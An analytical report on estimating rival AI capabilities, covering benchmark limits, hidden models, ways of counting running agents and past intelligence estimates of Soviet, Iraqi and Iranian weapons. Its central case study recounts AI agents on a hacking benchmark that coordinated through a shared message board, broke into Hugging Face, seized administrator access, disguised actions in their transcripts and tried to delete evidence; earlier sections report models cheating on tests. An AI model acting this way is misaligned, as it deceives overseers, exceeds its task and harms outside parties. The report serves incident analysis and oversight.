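Distillation could mislead a tester because the new model might do well on public benchmarks and much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The copied answers cover the kinds of question that the developer thought to ask, and developers know which public benchmarks people will judge them on. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it scored close to American models on public tests and far below them on PortBench.

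They fit other explanations about as well. Benchmark questions can leak into training data without any distillation, and a developer can train directly for well-known tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's poor cyber results. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The explanation is plausible, because a model that refuses to write attacks gives anyone distilling it little to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less work into cyber skills than its American competitors.

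Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The public dispute confuses whether a company collected another model's answers with how much those answers improved its own model. Account records could prove that a company collected millions of answers, but measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without them, which only the developer can do. The American companies that hold the account records also compete with the companies they accuse.

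American developers have made their models harder to copy, and Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If it does, reduced distillation will be only one possible cause, so the longer lag will not show how much distillation had helped Chinese developers. The United States was tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at the same time, and the ranking that Tom's Hardware quotes had just changed its methods in a way that moved Chinese models down slightly.

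The origin of a rival AI's abilities doesn't affect an estimate of what it can do today. A distilled model that can break into a bank's computers is as dangerous as one that learned to do so without copying another model. But the origin matters for forecasts, because a developer that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the models it copies, and may slow down if it loses access to them.

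### Saturated tests and cheating

Benchmarks stop being useful when all the good models get nearly everything right. On a set of 58 high-school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 97.8 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 95.0 per cent for Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show which model is better. On PortBench, by contrast, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and GLM-5.2 about 42.

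An average over many easy tests can therefore make two countries look almost equal. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Converting either percentage into a lead in months requires knowing how quickly scores on the index in question have been rising.

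Harder tests have a different problem, because models sometimes cheat by getting the answer without doing the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expresses capability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. METR put one model's time horizon at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. An agency that received only one of these figures could not tell how much it depended on the scoring.

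Irregular, an AI security company, found similar behaviour in GLM-5.3. According to The Straits Times, the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory, which the tests forbade. A tester who checked only the answers would have overestimated its ability to write new code. But a tester who discarded these runs would have lost useful evidence of the model's willingness to break rules. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test, so its score may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

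### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All these tests measure released models, and a developer's best model may still be inside the company. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that came out four months earlier. The gap between the two countries' internal models is then:

internal gap = release gap + time the American developer held its model back − time the Chinese developer held its model back

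A Chinese model might match an American one released four months earlier. If the American company kept its model for three months before release and the Chinese company kept its own for one, the internal gap is six months. If the Chinese company kept its model for six months instead, the internal gap is only one month. A tester can measure the gap between releases but usually has to guess how long each company kept its model.

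The United States first faced this problem seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1's scores in mathematics and coding were close to those of OpenAI's o1. Stock markets fell sharply, and many people concluded that the American lead had gone. OpenAI had told US officials that it was four to six months ahead. It had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and had already announced a stronger model, o3, that the public couldn't yet use. Judged by release dates alone, OpenAI's estimate was barely right. Much of the shock came from R1's low price and from how few people had been watching DeepSeek, and an estimate in months would not have conveyed either.

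The episode still affects how people read newer tests. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind for the past year, yet that many Americans suspect China has a secret advantage the benchmarks miss. Qian regards this suspicion mostly as anxiety, but it can't be dismissed entirely, because tests of released models are weak evidence about hidden ones.

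In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. For months outsiders couldn't tell whether a Chinese laboratory or agency secretly had a comparable model. A Chinese analyst who could test only generally available American models would have underestimated Anthropic, and an American analyst could be making the same mistake about China.

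Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company must therefore have had the model for at least two weeks, and probably longer, before outsiders could download it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete attacks. It produced a working attack in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos.

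That result comes from one company's test of a competitor. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, although the scenarios weren't identical. The House committees say China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity, but they cite Anthropic's comparison, so their statement doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's results. They also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

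None of this shows whether China has an unreleased model better than GLM-5.3. Nobody has published direct evidence of one, and the chip shortage makes a large hidden lead less likely. The tests may also become less informative if Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House report notes it has reportedly considered. Foreign testers would then see only the weaker models, and the measured lag would grow even if Chinese developers were catching up.

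## Counting the agents an AI has running

Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model are running, so an analyst counting the agents that work under an AI needs other evidence. The analyst can estimate how many agents the available chips could run, or use the traces that agents leave in logs, accounts, messages and network traffic.

### From chips to agents

Large models don't fit in the memory of a single chip, so an operator spreads each running copy across several. Each copy then generates text for many agents at once. The estimate is:

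agents = (chips ÷ chips per running copy) × agents served per copy

Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips. The other assumptions in this table are invented too:

| | Smaller copies, many agents each | Larger copies, few agents each |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips per copy | 16 | 64 |
| Running copies | 6,250 | about 1,560 |
| Agents per copy | 50 | 10 |
| Agents | 312,500 | about 15,600 |

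Two estimates of how many agents the same chips are running can differ by a factor of twenty, and an outsider usually can't check the assumptions behind either. Developers of closed models tend to keep the models' size secret. The number of agents per copy depends on the operator's software, how much text each agent has to keep in memory, and how slowly the operator is willing to let each agent work. If the model is open-weight, an analyst can run it and find the fewest chips that will hold a copy, but the operator may use more.

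A better chip count would help much less than knowing what share of the chips the operator sets aside for agents. If the chip count could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range of the estimate would grow from twentyfold to about fortyfold. If the share could be anything from 5 to 50 per cent, the estimate would run from about 780 agents to about 156,000, a 200-fold range.

Hardware is a better guide to the total work that agents can do than to their number. Suppose a copy of the AI generates 2,000 tokens a second. It could give ten agents 200 tokens a second each, or fifty agents 40 each, and the fifty would do about as much work as the ten, though the total usually rises somewhat as a copy serves more agents. Agents that are waiting for a program to finish need almost no chip time, so the operator can also keep far more agents open than the chips could serve at once.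 An agency that wants to know how fast a rival could search software for flaws should therefore estimate tokens per day.

The calculation is most useful as a rough upper limit, particularly for an AI with little hardware. If an AI outside its operator's control had access to 64 chips, it could run between 10 and 200 agents under the assumptions in the table. But if it stayed on its operator's chips, the calculation would not help, because those chips would support the same number of agents whether or not the agents were following instructions.

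### Counting from an operator's records

An operator can count its own agents directly, because its software starts each one. Anthropic has put the number on its internal platform at about 30,000. To compare that figure with another company's, an analyst would have to know whether each company counted the agents running at one moment or all those started over a longer period. Investigators often need to know how many agents took part in a particular unauthorised activity, which is harder to determine.

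The fullest public attempt at such a count followed an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had begun leaving one another messages in a shared software repository.

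OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. The three of them, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported these figures for the main message board up to 13 July:

| Counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched on the tests | At least tens of thousands |
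| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |

One of the investigators' two main sets of records was a copy of the part of the repository that held the message board, with about 20 million entries. Some 1.2 million of these began with a prefix that the agents used to mark their messages. But the agents had split long files into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling them, the investigators had about 63,000 messages, 6,000 files and a few thousand items they hadn't classified. Counting each prefixed entry as a message would have overestimated the traffic about seventeenfold.

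The other set was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of a single agent. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that contained signs of the intrusion. It later searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board and found 1,196, many of which it had already supplied. The count of 1,200 agents is therefore close to a count of transcripts. To estimate how many agents had joined the attack, the investigators had to classify what each one was doing.

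To check whether they were missing many agents, they also drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can only just support that claim, because even if they had traced every message, the true share could have been as low as 97 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence). Sampling messages is also a poor way to detect agents that read the board but seldom wrote on it.

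### What the records could not settle

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they say they could not rule out that it had.

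Agents had also disguised some of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that the record showed something else. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Subtler forgeries would have been harder to find, but if agents had been falsifying records on a large scale, the investigators would probably have found some intermediate cases. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages from the board and fail. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained much wider access to its systems, so agents could have deleted messages before the copy was made.

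Some of the activity was not in these records. Agents occasionally exchanged files through other services. OpenAI also started a new copy of the repository on 6 July, which cleared an earlier message board. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and couldn't count the earlier participants. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, so it may be able to count them.

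They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven they had identified as the attack's main coordinators. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Because the agents stopped, it is hard to judge how far the attack would have gone or how many agents would have joined it.

The number of agents taking part changed quickly during the attack. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part early on 11 July, and over 90 per cent had joined within hours of the first successful access to Hugging Face's data. Even with perfect records, an estimate made that morning would have been badly wrong by the afternoon.

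### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had none of the transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events and attributes them to an autonomous system operating across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". One agent can use several sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, so the disclosure doesn't show how many agents were running. The company did not know which model was responsible or whether it was open-weight.

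Hugging Face learned more after recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company still wrote of "the agent", in the singular.

That was a reasonable reading of its evidence. The 17,600 actions over those four and a half days averaged one every 22 seconds, which a single agent could keep up, while 700 agents would have needed only about 25 actions each. The number of actions was therefore almost no evidence about the number of agents. Many agents also worked through the same outside computer, so their traffic would have looked much like that of one busy attacker.

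An agency that had intercepted part of the message board could do better by comparing two samples. Suppose, using invented figures, that one day's messages contain the names of 200 agents and another day's contain 150, with 25 names in both. If every agent is equally likely to appear on either day, the total is about 200 × 150 ÷ 25, or 1,200. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. However, some agents post far more than others and are likely to appear in both samples, which makes the estimate too low. Agents that start or stop between the two days make it too high. Analysts may also fail to recognize a name. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

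Hugging Face also had to infer what the attacker wanted, and believed that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the tests. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that learning how the tests were scored seemed to be a stronger motive, since many of the agents had already concluded that their own tasks were impossible. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But agents in the transcripts recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

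### From the act to the attribution

OpenAI was slow to connect its agents to the attack, although it had seen parts of the same behaviour for weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The dates below come mainly from that report. The internal events were public by 5 August at the latest, when OpenAI described them in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

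| What the agents did | When | Discovered | Traced to OpenAI's agents | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began using the first message board | 12 May | About 26 May | About 26 May | By 5 August |
| Gained administrator access to the repository | 26 June | 5 July | By 6 July | By 5 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July, culprit unknown; 21 July, culprit named |
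| Took control of some of OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August |

Two of the three internal acts went unnoticed for more than a week, even though OpenAI owned the computers and held the logs. On 27 June a monitoring tool did flag unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the board was. The company paused some tests in early July to repair the repository, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

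OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July. On 20 July, while investigating what then looked like a separate problem, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's repository.

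Neither company's evidence was enough alone. OpenAI's network name could have meant that OpenAI was the attacker or another victim whose computers the attacker was using. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies compared their evidence in a day because both wanted an answer and neither suspected the other of malice. Rival governments might not exchange such records. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

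It took longer to establish how many agents there were than whose they were. Wijk and colleagues published their figures on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began. Both companies had revised their descriptions of the incident in the meantime. OpenAI, for instance, added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A government that had to respond in the first week would have known that an AI was probably responsible, but not whose it was or how many agents it was running.

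Delays calculated from known incidents are also likely to be too short. The table above omits acts that nobody ever notices, as well as those discovered later, such as an act from 2026 that comes to light in 2028. OpenAI's review dated the agents' first unexpected file in the repository to 20 April, more than a month before the earliest staff observation mentioned in its report. The table also omits cases that the operator keeps quiet about. Hugging Face might have gone on listing the attacker as unknown if OpenAI had said nothing.

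### One actor or many

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so they could be counted as 700 attackers or as one attacker with 700 copies. The agents had a lot in common. They often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because a similar model had written them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, which is more agreement than would be usual among 533 people.

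The agents didn't share a memory. Each had only the information from its own run and what it had read on the board, so a discovery spread when an agent posted it. The agents duplicated one another's work, devised conventions for claiming a job or vetoing an action, and sometimes conflicted.

The agents didn't have a single leader either. One long-running agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. If the sample represents all 1,200, about 360 agents worked under its direction at some point, though with so small a sample the figure could be anywhere from about 180 to 590. Only this smaller figure is an estimate of one AI's subordinate systems, since the 1,200 includes every agent in the network.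 The same agent handed out some assignments in the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of its main coordinators.

Which count to use depends on the decision. For an estimate of how many tasks the agents can attempt at once, each run should count separately. For a forecast of what they will do next, 700 copies are worth far fewer than 700 independent actors. Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations to which *n* correlated ones are equivalent:

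effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the decisions of any two agents. It ranges from 0, if they decide independently, to 1, if they always decide alike. With 700 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for this attack, but it was probably well above zero because the agents shared a model and read the same messages. Their behaviour is strong evidence of what the model does in that situation, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in other situations.

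After an earlier announcement about the attack, METR listed questions that an investigation of such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder, these include whether different copies of a model colluded and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues answered the first question in detail. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the second, which matters more to a government judging what threat the same model might pose in future.

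Even an exact count of running agents may not be enough to contain them. The attack slowed when most of the agents involved stopped on 12 July, but the rest continued until Hugging Face shut them out the next day. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

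## Past estimates of rivals' secret weapons

Outsiders can rarely check an estimate of a rival's AI, because the facts are still secret. But governments have declassified files and held inquiries about some past secret weapons, so outsiders can check those older estimates. In the five cases below, analysts underestimated the rival twice, overestimated it twice, and in the fifth case found a hidden plant before it was running.

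### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. They put the earliest "remotely possible" date at mid-1950, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

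Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error mainly to underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet programme was short of uranium. They did not know that by 1946 it was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

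The analysts did have contrary evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and shipping papers later showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. Each month's shipment was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate the Soviet Union would have used up the uranium the analysts thought it had, roughly 2,700 tons, in less than four years.

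Either the calcium reports or the geological figures had to be wrong. The analysts kept the geological figures and concluded in June 1947 that Soviet scientists had at best a small pilot reactor. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have had little experience with evidence from secret sources. The surveys covered only deposits found before the war, although they looked like hard data.

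The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would need as long for each stage as the Americans had, so they called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a first bomb. They underestimated how much Soviet scientists gained from German experts, published American research, spies, and knowing that a bomb would work. British analysts, who expected a bomb by January 1951, also based their estimate mainly on the supply of uranium, so the rough agreement between the two allies did little to confirm either estimate.

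American agencies were better at detecting the test than at predicting it. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Department was regularly operating an interim network for detecting nuclear tests by the spring of 1949. Aircraft collected radioactive debris within days of the explosion, and President Truman announced the test in September.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were pulling ahead, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares US intelligence agencies' forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that later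 analysis established. The September 1961 figures below come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

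The forecasters could follow the SS-6 missile's test flights, so they had good evidence that it worked, but they had very little evidence of how many the Soviet Union was making. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had claimed in February 1959 that mass production was under way, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

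In reality the SS-6 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it couldn't hold its fuel for long and each site needed a huge amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller missile. They stopped at four launchers, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

In August 1960, forecasts of Soviet launchers for mid-1963 still ranged from 200 (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force), and the CIA director favoured 400. The agencies had identified no operational launch sites apart from the test range. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they acknowledged relying partly on what they knew of Soviet strategic thinking. They also calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the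 assumptions to be useful.

The Air Force thought the sites were in areas nobody had photographed. The Army's intelligence chief replied that the agencies were overestimating because they dismissed negative evidence, and arithmetic supports him. At eight launchers per site, the forecast for mid-1961 implied 18 to 25 sites, most of which should have been under construction by early 1960. Suppose American spy planes had photographed only a fifth of the likely areas (an invented figure) and could recognise a site under construction. If the sites were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 18 would have been 0.8¹⁸, or about 2 per cent.

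Parkinson and Potter also point out that the dissenting forecasts served the short-term interests of the services that made them. The Air Force ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, and could use a high estimate of Soviet forces to argue for more of both. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy doesn't show that they were impartial.

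Three kinds of evidence corrected the estimate. A new Soviet missile exploded on the test range in October 1960, which eventually helped analysts realise that the SS-6 would have a successor. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. From June, satellite photographs showed what the Soviet Union was building. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to have launchers, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year.

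Even the lower figure was too high, but the new forecast for mid-1963 was right. Launch sites took about 18 months or more to build, so analysts could count those under construction and estimate when they would be ready. The agencies had not been wrong about all Soviet missiles, since the same evidence supported their existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers later in the 1960s by about as much as they had earlier overestimated it.

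### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its secret programme to make them. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on these weapons under civilian cover. The centre of the civilian part was Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical organisation.

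Western agencies suspected that a programme existed but badly underestimated its size. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the CIA blamed weapons research, as The Spectator (1993) recounted. By the mid-1980s the United States was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. But a laboratory that studies dangerous microbes may be developing vaccines or weapons, and satellite photographs of the building seldom show which.

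The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only when senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, arrived in Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, defected in 1992, according to the University of Maryland (2013). In *Biohazard*, Alibek later described a network of more than forty sites.

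The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before its first major defector. The Soviet state could stop its scientists from travelling, which made it hard for them to report the programme abroad. The defectors from Biopreparat's management had no access to the highest-level decisions, so their accounts are better evidence of what weapons the Soviet Union could make than of how its leaders intended to use them.

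The Soviet government also wrongly believed that the United States had continued its biological weapons programme after giving it up in 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who describe an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine programme. They think the campaign may have reinforced the Soviet belief and so encouraged the Soviet programme.

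### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 American agencies said with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. They estimated that it had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the United States and its allies invaded the following March, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. The group found some old chemical munitions but no large stocks.

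The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence passed on his statements, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency turned them into almost 100 reports. All of these depended on one man whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used at one site, but analysts took the wall for an attempt at deception and continued to believe him. He later admitted he had made the story up.

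A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found a subtler error in the chemical estimate. Analysts had seen more suspicious tanker trucks at Iraqi depots in 2002 and thought activity was increasing. But the United States had also begun photographing those depots more often, which by itself would have produced more sightings. To judge whether activity is increasing, analysts need to divide the number of sightings by the number of times they looked.

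Three agencies dissented from parts of the estimate. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The government's leading centrifuge experts, at the Energy Department, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Iraq had used such tubes in artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread biological agents. None of the three rejected the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

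### Fordow

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. International inspectors visited a month later and found the plant still under construction, with no centrifuges installed. Iran confirmed that it planned to install about 3,000. It did not begin enriching uranium there until December 2011.

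The analysts had known what to look for, since American agencies had judged in 2007 that if Iran made uranium for a bomb, it would probably do so at a covert site. Officials said after the announcement that they had watched Fordow for several years. At first the tunnels could have had several purposes, so the agencies waited to disclose the site until construction had gone far enough to show that it was for centrifuges. If they had published their suspicions at the start, Iran could easily have offered an innocent explanation or changed its plans.

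The number of centrifuges was better evidence of the plant's purpose than its location under a mountain. A plant with 3,000 centrifuges could not supply a nuclear power station, but it could make enough material for about one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a protected reserve in case of an attack on its main plant at Natanz, which would also explain why it built the plant underground. The agencies had identified the plant correctly, but this did not establish whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

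### Causes that recur

In both the missile forecasts and the Iraq estimate, analysts too readily inferred what a rival was doing from what it could do. Agencies can find this hard to avoid, because governments often prefer forecasts based on capacity. An agency that assumes a rival will build everything it can is also unlikely to be accused of ignoring a threat. In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why they had changed the yardstick.

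Underestimating a rival once can also lead analysts to overestimate it the next time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than American agencies had thought. In 2002, many analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. They had reason to distrust their sources, but a failed search should still have lowered their estimate somewhat.

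Suppose a search has a 60 per cent chance of finding evidence if the weapons exist, and a 5 per cent chance of turning up something misleading if they don't. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. An analyst who thought it 80 per cent likely that the weapons existed should lower that estimate to about 63 per cent if the search finds nothing. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding real weapons, finding nothing should hardly change the estimate. Agencies therefore need to work out how likely a search is to find real weapons before they learn its result.

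Sites and equipment with both civilian and military uses cause errors in both directions. Biopreparat's institutes looked civilian but worked on biological weapons, while ordinary Iraqi equipment looked like part of a weapons programme. An agency's dissent isn't a reliable sign that the majority is wrong. The State Department's intelligence bureau was right to dissent about Iraq's nuclear programme, but the Air Force's dissents over Soviet missiles were further from the truth than the majority view. In both disputes, the agency's reasons for dissenting were more useful than the fact that it dissented.

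These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write a lot about errors that led to panic or war, and much less about correct estimates that changed nothing. The accurate estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles is hardly remembered, although it appeared in the same documents as the missile gap. Governments also keep some successes secret to protect their sources, and a programme that nobody discovered can't appear in any history. One success in five cases therefore doesn't measure how often agencies are right. Measuring that requires statistical studies of many forecasts.

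Good clues also look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. The Bitterfeld calcium stands out now because historians know that it mattered. In 1960, analysts reviewed about 95 possible ICBM launch locations, could confirm only the test range, and classed nearly 80 of the others as doubtful or negative.

### How far AI resembles these weapons

Satellites can photograph large data centres while they are being built, as they can missile sites. Analysts in 1961 recognised launch sites partly because they looked like the installations on the Soviet test range. Epoch AI used the same method when it matched buildings in Mississippi to an Amazon site in Indiana. Counting ICBM launchers did much to settle the dispute because a launcher has only one use. But data centres that look alike may be used for completely different work.

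Algorithms and unreleased models are more like biological weapons research, because outsiders depend on insiders to learn about them. But AI developers, unlike Biopreparat, release many of their models for anyone to test. An agency can therefore establish the minimum capability of a rival's AI with much more confidence than Western agencies could for Soviet biological weapons.

The uranium error may be the most relevant to estimates of Chinese AI. Those estimates often start from the supply of advanced chips, another scarce input whose export the United States and its allies try to control. Smuggling can make the supply larger than it looks, and better methods can get more from each chip, much as Soviet engineers made do with poor ore. A developer may also need less time to copy a proven idea than another developer needed to discover it. DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 preview within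 months, may be an example. But analysts can compare chip counts with sales, customs records and the performance of released models, so a large error should be easier to notice than it was in 1947.

If the chips are already in place, the number of AI agents running can also grow much faster than a stock of bombs or missiles. Building a second atomic bomb takes more uranium and more work, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to any suitable chips it has. A thief who steals the model's parameters can do the same.

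The missile case suggests that advance notice matters more to forecasting than the speed of growth. Soviet launchers increased from 4 to 38 in a year, but analysts still forecast the 1963 total correctly because they could see the sites in advance. Data centres give similar notice, but a new training method or a decision to reassign chips may give none. The agencies took 19 months, from February 1960 to September 1961, to correct their missile estimate. Chinese developers progressed from R1 to GLM-5.3 in about the same time. A correction that slow today could describe models that their developers had already replaced.

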